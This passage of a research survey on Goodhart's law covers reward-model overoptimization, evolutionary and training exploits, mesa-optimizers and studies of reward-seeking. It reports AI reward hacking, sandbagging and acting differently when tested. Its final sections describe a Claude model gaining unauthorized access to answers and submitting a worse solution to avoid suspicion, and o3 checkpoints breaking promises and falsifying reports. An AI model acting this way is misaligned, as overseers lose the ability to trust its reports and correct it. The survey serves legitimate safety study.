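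The founding measurements come from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking every result with people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its "gold" score as the true goal.

The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

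The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient α gives the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how quickly the losses catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and is back to zero at d = α/β.

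Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 draws. It falls to about 0.66 by 60,000 draws and reaches zero at about 24 million. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it still fit. A similar formula, R = d(α − β log d), fitted reinforcement learning. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and could withstand more optimization. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

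"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, for example by making them much longer. The paper describes its models as too weak for adversarial Goodhart, so by its account the overoptimization it measured is non-adversarial.

### Do more capable models exploit more?

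If exploitation depended on working out the evaluator's weaknesses, more capable models should be better at it. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing both against the same small proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. A second comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results.

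This is good evidence that overoptimization doesn't require a clever optimizer, but weaker evidence that cleverness makes no difference. The experiment, which Gao and colleagues describe as a brief exploration, covered only two model sizes, one five times the other. It was also synthetic, and because the gold model was a reward model of the same general kind as the proxies, they may have shared errors that the experiment couldn't detect. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, with abrupt changes in behaviour, and points out that testing two model sizes can't rule out such a threshold.

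Newer experiments have given mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested models of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters against language-model judges. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest model reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for a 4-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models peaked near the end of the recorded training. The paper suggests that larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but doesn't identify a mechanism.

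In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against a weak checker that marked medical answers using a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of false credits, those a stronger panel of judges rejected, grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. In *SpecBench* (2026), nearly all the coding agents did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests of the same software. The strongest agents had the smallest gaps between visible and hidden test results, though not zero.

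These studies measure different things. Gao and colleagues located the peak by divergence, the study of generative judges located it by training steps, and SpecBench compared finished programs. Ability also has opposing effects, since a more capable model may find the evaluator's errors sooner but is better at the task itself. In all of these studies, weak models exploit errors too, sometimes more than strong ones.

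### The evaluator's knowledge limits the gain

The formula for best-of-n sampling describes how performance depends on the amount of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of information behind the proxy. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the optimized policy has a divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality is at most roughly

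σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The formula combines two limits. A policy that has to stay close to blind choice can't improve much on it, which gives the K term. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any other answer, so the expected quality of any other answer is the average. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant answer that appeared in the comparisons, and the expected quality of that answer grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

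The second limit applies to any policy that relies on the comparisons, whatever its abilities. Once a search has used up the information in the comparisons, the proxy score can keep rising but the true gain can't. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the permitted divergence only in line with log(pM).

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 draws. √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score each proxy could achieve. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flattening. The researchers only selected from existing answers and left training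 policies to future work.

### When more search does no harm

Overoptimization is not inevitable. Wahi gives the simplest exception, an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score. All its scores are wrong, but the ranking is right, so the option with the highest score is still the best one.

Errors that differ between outputs can be harmless too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where overoptimizing the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign version, where the metric stops correlating with the goal but performance on the goal keeps improving.

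This may sound contradictory, but it happens when the true value V and the error X both follow normal distributions and V varies more. Suppose we keep only outputs whose proxy score exceeds some threshold, and then raise the threshold. Within the shrinking group that remains, the correlation between score and true value approaches zero. The group's average true value still rises in proportion to the threshold, at the rate

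(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

If V and X are independent, the covariance is zero and this becomes the formula for regressional Goodhart from the first section. A high score then no longer identifies the best output in the group, but the group as a whole keeps improving. A lost correlation alone therefore doesn't show that optimization has become harmful.

The result of optimization depends on how often the evaluator makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that are independent of true value. If the errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, enough optimization can raise the true value without limit. If they are *heavy-tailed*, very large errors are common enough that an extremely high score probably comes from one. The selected outputs are then no better on average than unselected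 ones.

Kwa and colleagues also show that limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the heavy-tailed problem. A policy can behave almost as before but occasionally produce an output with a huge error. This can raise its average score as high as you like while its divergence stays close to zero and its average quality barely changes. The two open reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they think errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

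Independence matters a great deal. Gui and colleagues assume that quality has an upper and a lower limit, as it does when answers are either right or wrong, and work out the limit of best-of-*n* sampling as *n* grows. The table combines their results with Wahi's case.

| The evaluator's errors | Effect of more and more draws on true quality |
|---|---|
| The same for every output | Improves as if the metric were perfect |
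| Normally distributed, independent of quality | Continues to improve towards the maximum |
| Laplace-distributed (large errors somewhat more common), independent of quality | Improves, then levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the average of an unselected output |
| Normally distributed, but most variable for poor outputs | Can end below the average |

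In the last case, no error needs to be unusual for its type. If the scores of good answers vary by a few points and those of poor answers by dozens, poor answers will get the highest scores in a large pool. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an even worse example, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true value is smallest. Optimizing the metric then drives the true value to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

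None of these conditions depends on the optimizer's goals or knowledge. The same three-step procedure can be safe with one evaluator and harmful with another.

The way true quality changes as *n* grows also varies. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. They state that true quality can change direction at most once. Gui and colleagues prove a more general limit, that true quality can't change direction more often than the curve relating an output's rank to its expected quality. So if higher-ranked outputs are always at least as good on average, more draws never lower expected quality.

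Harm from best-of-n sampling may be fairly uncommon at ordinary pool sizes. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six, all of which involved writing code. One of these reward models did best with two draws, and by 32 draws the share of correct programs had fallen by about 6 percentage points. Three others did harm as soon as there was any selection, and the loss reached 17 points with one of them.

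However, each pool contained only 32 answers, and an error that affects one answer in 1,000 would appear in about 3% of such pools. Gui and colleagues therefore warn that no finite pool can show that a larger one would be safe.

### Falling creatures and a hidden photograph

Exploits also turn up in systems that contain no information about people. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. They note that evolution lacks foresight and intentions, and that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often easier for it than achieving the result the researchers intended.

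In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across land. He scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped to see limbs or snake-like motions. The creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Falling gave them a high speed, and some added somersaults to go further. Sims solved the problem by giving the creatures time to fall before the scoring began.

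Another group used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. The software applied forces that would have seriously endangered a real aircraft, but they were so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

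In each of these cases, the evaluator scored an output wrongly but kept working. A process without aims can also disable its evaluator. In one experiment, the fitness score compared each evolved program's output with target files stored on the computer. One program deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to that program and to all the others.

In one case, evolution produced behavior that looks like deception. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs he always used in the test.

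Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, which only partly worked. Some organisms performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterwards. He eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. No organism needed to understand the test, because only the mutants that happened to stop at the right inputs survived.

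Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions to make a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't use them to estimate how often evolution exploits a metric. The anecdotes do show that evolution can do this without any model of a human evaluator, and that the exploits can be quite elaborate.

Gradient training can produce similar results. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a system that learned to translate between aerial photographs and street maps, using about 1,000 images of each. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing realistic-looking images and for recovering the original photograph from the map. The map's visible features were supposed to carry the information needed to recover the photograph.

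The recovered photographs included details that were not visible in the maps. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed only solid grey there. The first network had encoded the details of the photograph in a faint signal spread through the map, and the second had learned to decode it. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, or saving the map as a compressed JPEG, was enough to change the recovered photograph drastically.

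A solution that used only the map's visible content could not have scored as well. A map doesn't show roof colours or the position of every tree, so many different photographs correspond to the same map, and the visible content isn't enough to reconstruct the original exactly. The score still rewarded exact reconstruction, and training produced a solution that met this requirement without relying on the visible content alone.

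Chu and colleagues describe the training procedure as "continually mounting an adversarial attack" on the second network. An adversarial attack, in the technical sense they intend, searches for a small change to a network's input that makes the network produce a chosen output, and the training objective has the same mathematical form. The second network was also being trained and became easier to steer as training went on, so they say it may even have been cooperating.

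## Does a powerful search, or natural selection, count as an adversary?

Under the exploitation reading, a search or natural selection is an adversary whenever it scores high by exploiting a metric's errors. Under the rival-goal reading, a search that only ranks options by score is not an adversary, because it has no goal besides the score, but it can still find or produce something with its own goal. How often that happens depends on what counts as having a goal, and writers on AI, philosophy and biology use different standards.

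### Searches that find agents

*Embedded Agency* argues that even someone who builds an AI helper from scratch should worry about adversaries, because a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that "implement adversarial strategies". The elements could be plans, computer programs or neural networks. A search through enough programs would find some that make plans, and some of those plans would serve goals that the person running the search doesn't share.

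This claim is about what a search can find and doesn't imply that the search is an agent. For example, an employer who ranks applicants by a test score may hire a thief, even though the ranking procedure is not an agent.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives a clear example using the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Its user wants predictions that stay accurate forever but can only check them against the data so far. One of the programs might contain an agent that predicts well for a while to gain influence, then uses its later predictions to manipulate the world. That agent has its own goal and exploits how the user selects hypotheses, while the prior itself only compares predictions with data.

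In Garrabrant's Mars example, adversaries inside a search suggest getting to Mars by building a deadly superintelligence. A search could return the same plan without any adversaries inside it. Suppose it just lists plans, estimates each one's chance of reaching Mars and returns the plan with the highest. If the estimates are 60% for a rocket programme and 95% for a superintelligence, it returns the deadly plan, although nothing in the search wanted anyone dead. The superintelligence may have goals, but it doesn't exist until somebody carries out the plan, so it had no influence on the choice.

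On the rival-goal reading, the version with adversaries is adversarial Goodhart and the version without them is extremal. Garrabrant's tentative remedy, optimizing a simple proxy very hard, might remove whatever an adversary has secretly added. But in the version without adversaries, the superintelligence is the reason the plan scores so well, so a harder search by the same score would keep it.

*Embedded Agency* lists the four kinds of Goodhart's law in the rough order in which they appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. That order makes sense if adversaries are agents, since only a powerful search over a rich space is likely to find one. It fits the exploitation reading badly, because Karl Sims's falling creatures exploited a metric with only the computing power available in 1994.

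A search can also return something that behaves like a patient adversary without being an agent. In a problem from *Embedded Agency*, a user wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be catastrophic. The user can't understand the code and can only run it. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing 0. The longest possible delay before the 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so no practical test is long enough to rule out every bad program. *Embedded Agency* uses this problem to illustrate the treacherous turn, but the program needn't be planning to betray anyone. A loop that prints 1 while counting to a large number, then prints 0, would pass the same tests.

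### Does a system need protection from its own planner?

Researchers on AI alignment forums have debated whether the properties that make a system safe must be *adversarially robust*, meaning that they hold even when something searches for inputs that break them. A public chatbot needs some of this robustness because some users try to make it misbehave. It is less obvious why a system would need protection from itself when nobody gave it a rival goal.

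One side argues that a powerful search can count as an adversary, and uses a planner as the example. Many designs include a *value function*, which a system learns from rewards or human feedback and uses to rate predicted outcomes. The planner looks for the plan with the highest rating. If the value function badly overrates some outcomes and the planner searches well, it will tend to find those outcomes because they have the highest ratings. The planner needs no ill will to do this, and nothing in the system marks those outcomes as mistakes.

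The other side denies that a capable system has to choose in this way. People usually think of a few plans, mostly variations on what has worked before, rather than searching every possible plan for the one that would impress them most. They also avoid lines of thought that they expect to mislead them. A system that valued something could plan the same way. It would have no reason to look for a plan that only fooled its judgement, because such a plan wouldn't get it what it valued.

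Suppose a gardening robot is meant to grow ripe tomatoes. In training, everything round and red on a vine was a ripe tomato, so the robot's value function also counts green tomatoes painted red. The robot has three plans.

| Plan | Ripe tomatoes | Present value function's rating of the resulting garden | Rating the robot would receive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | 40 | 40 | 40 |
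| Paint the green tomatoes | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Rewrite the value function | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A robot that maximizes the rating it will receive rewrites the value function. *Embedded Agency* describes an alternative from Daniel Dewey, in which the system predicts the outcome of each plan and rates it with its current value function. A robot built this way has no reason to rewrite the value function, because its current one gives no credit for a garden without red tomatoes. But it still paints the tomatoes, because its current value function gives the painted garden 300.

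The second side of the debate has in mind a robot unlike either of these. This robot waters the plants because it wants ripe tomatoes. It may rate a few plans to compare them, but a high rating is a side effect of finding a good plan, not its goal.

One side assumes that the system optimizes the evaluator's output, and the other that it optimizes what the evaluator stands for. Each argument seems right about the system it describes. A strong search for the highest rating will find the paint, but a robot that wants ripe tomatoes won't look for it. Which kind of system a given training method produces is still an open question.

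*Embedded Agency* raises a similar problem about the parts of a single system. In its example, one part of an agent forms beliefs, and another part acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may do better by fooling the other part than by acting well. The example is deliberately crude, but the problem is general. A designer who wants each part to "do X" may instead get one that tries to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X".

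The main objection to the second side is that no robot has direct access to the number of ripe tomatoes. It recognizes them by a concept learned in training, and if that concept includes painted ones, painting achieves its goal and the robot has no reason to treat it as an error. Defenders reply that painting and growing take different steps. Training rewarded watering and never painting, so a robot with a slightly wrong concept could keep growing real tomatoes. This reply is more convincing for a robot that sticks to familiar methods than for an inventive one, which would probably discover painting sooner or later.

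The objection has an odd consequence for the rival-goal reading. The robot that paints to maximize its rating is not an adversary, because it wants only the metric, even though it searches for the evaluator's errors. A robot that has come to want round red things for their own sake has a goal besides the metric, and therefore a rival goal, even if it never thinks about its evaluator. The second side's design would therefore remove the search for errors, but if training went wrong, the robot could still have a rival goal.

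Whatever a system wants, it also matters how hard it searches. *Embedded Agency* discusses the *quantilizer*, which takes plans from a distribution that its user trusts and picks one at random from the top fraction *f* by rating. If the average error across the trusted distribution is at most *c*, the quantilizer overestimates its chosen plan by at most

c/f

on average. With an average error of 0.01 points, picking from the top 1% can bring an average overestimate of up to 1 point, and picking from the top 0.01% up to 100 points. Someone who thinks of five familiar plans and takes the best faces a similar limit, with *f* at one-fifth. A planner that takes the best of a billion plans has almost no guarantee.

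The second side's argument is also about how a trained system thinks, and it doesn't cover the process that trains it. A robot might splash red paint on a tomato by accident, and training would reinforce this if the value function supplied the reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses helper models, which train or monitor a main system. It considers exploitation more likely when the helper's output directly provides the training signal, and less likely when the optimization pursues a goal largely independent of that output, such as when the helper is a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. The likelihood also depends on the main system's abilities, including how much computing power it has for developing an exploit.

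### Being optimized for something and optimizing for it

Supporters of the second side often point out that heavy training on a score doesn't make a system seek that score. Language models are trained very heavily to predict text accurately, yet they don't normally steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction precise by separating a system's purpose, which is what something optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for.

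A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle. It has no goal, because it doesn't search for ways to keep the water in. Its designer did the searching. For Hubinger and colleagues, a system has a goal only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, and the objective must be explicitly represented inside the system. (They reserve the word "optimizer" for systems like this, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in these sections.)

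By this standard, best-of-n sampling and gradient training both have goals, because each runs a search and contains the score that guides it. But that score is the metric the user supplied, so neither has a rival goal.

A trained network may have no goal at all. Image classifiers are built to label pictures accurately, but they don't generally search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective only has to produce good results in training, so it may differ from the one the developer specified.

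In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors happen to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would do equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would go to the red objects. If it plans its routes by searching for red things, it has a goal other than the metric, and training selected it because the original mazes didn't distinguish it from an agent that looks for doors.

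This agent is like the basketball applicant who wore thick soles without knowing that height mattered, because it doesn't need to know how anyone scores it. It is also fairly harmless as an adversary, at least in this maze, because it scores badly as soon as the doors are no longer the red things, and a user who was still counting doors would notice.

The standard depends on mechanism, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system meets it. Hubinger and colleagues observe that any system behaves as if it were optimizing some objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly optimizes the uninformative objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

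### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is usually the easiest way to predict a chess program. You assume that it wants to win, work out which move would help most, and expect that move. Dennett held that anything we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that no further fact about its insides could show otherwise.

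Best-of-n sampling passes this test if we treat it as wanting a high score, but that score is still the user's metric. Under natural selection, Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past his limit on replication rates by not replicating when they received his test inputs. An observer who treated the population as an opponent that wanted to replicate faster would have correctly predicted that it would find a way past his test, and that it would look for another when he changed the inputs.

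The same description doesn't fit a single organism, which responded to its inputs in a fixed way and couldn't look for anything. The opponent is the evolving population, whose apparent goal, faster replication, was what Ofria wanted to prevent. So under the intentional stance, natural selection can be an adversary with a rival goal.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition gives a different result, at least if we take it literally, because natural selection doesn't represent an objective anywhere. They compare evolution to a training process that selects organisms for genetic fitness, but warn that the analogy won't hold up under close scrutiny. In the analogy, plants follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, while humans also search for ways to get what they want. Human goals differ from genetic fitness, which is why some people decide not to have children. *Embedded Agency* says in a footnote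 that one can think of evolution as an optimizer for many things, or as no optimizer at all.

### Interests without intentions

Biologists often attribute goals to organisms that may not intend anything, a practice known as teleonomic reasoning. A peahen may choose mates as if she wanted to maximize her offspring's fitness, even if she has no such intention. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) use this reasoning in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to compare failures of measurement in economics, neuroscience and ecology.

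In their account, a *regulator* has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select *agents*. Pressure towards failure arises when the agents' rewards or survival depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal to the same extent. Neither condition requires intentions or awareness. Other forces may keep this pressure from causing failure. For instance, a company may go bankrupt if its internal targets drift too far from making money.

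John and colleagues use the word "agent" very broadly. In their AI examples, the agents are potential strategies or outcomes. In drug addiction, they are representations in the brain that compete for its limited resources, and John and colleagues say that these representations cannot game anything. The drug directly raises the brain's signal of value, so the brain gives drug-seeking a higher priority. If every agent in this sense were an adversary, every answer in a best-of-n pool would be one.

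Some of their biological cases do involve a conflict of interest, though. Newborn marsupials must crawl to a teat to survive, and some mothers have more young than teats. In one observation, 18 newborn Virginia opossums reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret the race as a test that uses speed as a proxy for health. The newborns have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. The weak infant's interest in surviving then conflicts with the mother's interest in raising the healthiest young.

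Weeds that resemble crops are closer to Garrabrant's model. A farmer uses appearance as a proxy and pulls up whatever doesn't look like the crop, so the weeds that look most like it survive and reproduce. Weeds and crops need the same soil and light, so they have the kind of conflict over common resources that Garrabrant describes. But no weed knows what the farmer is looking for. Weeds come to beat the farmer's proxy reliably because selection preserves those that happen to resemble the crop, unlike the applicant in thick soles, who beat the coach's metric once by luck.

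By the biological standard, natural selection produces adversaries but is not one itself. In this case, the weeds are the ones with an interest. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, and it would favour the crop just as readily if the crop reproduced better.

| Case | Does it search internally for something besides the metric? | Does treating it as an agent with a rival goal predict its behaviour? | Does it have a biological interest besides the metric? |
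|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | No | No, only as an agent that wants the metric | No |
| Maze agent that plans routes to red things | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ofria's digital organisms | No | Yes, for the population | Yes, if digital organisms count |
| Weeds that resemble crops | No | Yes, over many generations | Yes |

Best-of-n sampling has no rival goal on any of the three standards. For other systems, the standard affects what someone must show before claiming that a system is free of adversarial Goodhart because it has no rival goal. On Hubinger and colleagues' standard, the evidence has to come from inside the system, so a long record of good behaviour isn't enough. On Dennett's, behaviour is the right evidence, but a new situation can change the verdict, as the blue doors would for the maze agent. On the biological standard, we would look at the system's history, especially whether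 its parts or their copies compete to persist. An ordinary training run that keeps one model and adjusts it has little of this competition, while a population of self-copying programs has a great deal.

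## What changes when a system knows how it is scored?

A system that has a model of its evaluator can work out exploits instead of finding them by chance, adapt them to a new evaluator, and notice when nobody is scoring it. This knowledge doesn't give it a goal besides the score. A rival goal gives it a reason to do well on a test and behave differently afterwards. The table gives an example of each combination.

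| | No evaluator model | Evaluator model |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival goal** | Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring answer | A coding agent that reads the checking program and wants only to pass |
| **Rival goal** | The maze agent that plans routes to red things | An AI system that behaves well in training so that its developer won't change its goal |

The coding agent is in this table on the assumption that it wants only to pass, which a transcript can rarely prove. The last cell contains the system from Garrabrant's treacherous turn. All four systems can be adversaries under the exploitation reading, but only those in the bottom row can be under the rival-goal reading, and only the one in the last cell under Garrabrant's original model.

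### What an evaluator model adds

The most direct benefit is that the system needs fewer trials to find an exploit. In the earlier example of an exploit that raises the score only when five features appear together, blind search needs about 100,000 tries. A system that has read the scoring code can include all five in its first output.

Modeling the evaluator also helps a system when the evaluator changes. Suppose a judge that rewards long answers is replaced by one that rewards a confident tone. A model that has only learned to write long answers will keep writing them until further training removes the habit, whereas one that has learned to find out what its judge rewards can switch as soon as it reads the new judge's instructions.

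Finally, a model of its evaluator can help a system tell a test from real use. Charles Ofria's digital organisms did this without such a model, but only for the inputs that selection had exposed them to. A system that understands what tests are for can recognize one it has never seen before, perhaps by noticing that the company in the test scenario has only six customers and no past emails.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Scoring well isn't enough. The paper's "grader" is what this report calls an evaluator, and can be a reward model in training, a test program or a monitor that watches the model in use.

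### What only a rival goal adds

Suppose a system can do a test task properly and score 10, or divert some computing power to its own project and score 4. The developer will release it if it scores 10 and retrain it if it scores 4. A system that wants only a high score will do the task properly. A system that cares only about its project will probably do the same, because diverting computing power now would give the project a few hours of computing, while waiting until it is released could give the project years.

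The test results don't distinguish these two systems. Once the scoring stops, only the system with a project of its own has a reason to divert whatever it can to that project.

The score-seeker's behaviour may also change when nobody is scoring, because nothing it wants then depends on the quality of its work. It might continue from habit or cut corners. Højmark and colleagues warn that with no grader present, such a model's behaviour is no longer anchored to what its developers intend. A change after the test is therefore weak evidence of a rival goal. Stronger evidence would be new behaviour that serves the same aim in many different situations, especially if the system will give up some of its score for that aim.

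Even when a system deliberately gives up score, its aim can be unclear. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have been protecting some other aim, or it may just have wanted a good score that would stand rather than a perfect one that somebody would cancel.

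Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish *terminal* reward-seekers, which seek the grader's approval for its own sake, from *instrumental* ones, which seek it to protect another objective. Only the instrumental kind has a rival goal in the terms used here. They deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both, because under oversight both kinds do what they think the grader rewards.

A system that has a rival goal but no model of its evaluator cannot time its behaviour. The maze agent, for example, heads for red things whether or not anyone is counting doors. A treacherous turn requires both a rival goal, which supplies the motive, and some way of recognizing when the test has ended.

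### Tests that separate the cases

Researchers can test whether a system exploits its knowledge of the scoring rules by giving it the same tasks with and without access to them and counting its exploits each time. Comparing only its scores would be misleading, since the rules often contain legitimate information about the task. If the system exploits the metric less when it can't see the rules, it was probably using them. If hiding them makes no difference, the system may still have a model of the evaluator, because a capable system can guess the rules from similar tests. Hiding the rules also doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which needs only the scores. Neither result is much evidence about whether the system has rival goals, because a scout who earns a commission and an agent that wants only to pass would both use the rules if they could.

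Another test is to patch the evaluator and count the tries before a new exploit appears. The old exploit's failure is weak evidence, since it should stop working whatever produced it. If 1 in 1,000 of a model's ordinary outputs would fool the patched evaluator, blind sampling has about a 0.5% chance of finding one within five tries. A system that does so after each of several patches is almost certainly using information about the evaluator.

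This inference depends on how often ordinary outputs fool the patched evaluator. If one in five does, finding an exploit in five tries is unremarkable. A slow recovery is also hard to interpret, because the patch may have left few errors to find. As with hiding the metric, the speed of recovery shows how a system looks for exploits but doesn't show why it does so.

Researchers can also lead a system to believe that nobody is observing it. If its behaviour changes, it is responding to signs of observation. The response could be a reflex, like that of Ofria's organisms, but this is less likely if the sign is new to the system, such as a document announcing that monitoring has ended. What the system does when it believes it is unobserved is evidence of whether it has a rival goal.

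If a system behaves the same after being told how it is scored, it may be trustworthy, it may not have noticed the information, or it may not believe the researchers. Disbelief is a problem in practice. Højmark and colleagues found transcripts in which models recognised that they were being tested on whether they would side with the grader. One model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another treated the stated grader preference as a trap.

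### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To get around this problem, Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained beliefs into models instead of stating them in a prompt. They wrote thousands of synthetic news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents about what different authorities prefer. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so a model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

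Their early experiments changed only one authority's preference at a time and failed. Models tended to conclude that whatever one authority liked, the others would like too. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a coding style *f* while users prefer the alternative, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

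R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*),

where R is the rate at which the model uses style *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the intended authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four evaluations.

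Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies from different stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Comparisons between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little.

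In an experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
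|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint had a model of its evaluator and used it, because its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader and the leadership changed, without any trial and error against a new grader. The result doesn't show a rival goal, since a model whose only goal was a high score would act this way too. It comes from training checkpoints in coding tasks, and the researchers expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting.

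Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. So learning to exploit a metric can make a model much more sensitive to the grader, or only slightly more. They note that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any general drive to please graders.

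### What models write about their graders

A model's written reasoning is easier to collect than results from dozens of retrained copies, but less reliable. In evaluations that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, 30% to 32% of transcripts from the early and late o3 checkpoints contained explicit reasoning about graders. Final actions were aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, so some of those actions came without that reasoning.

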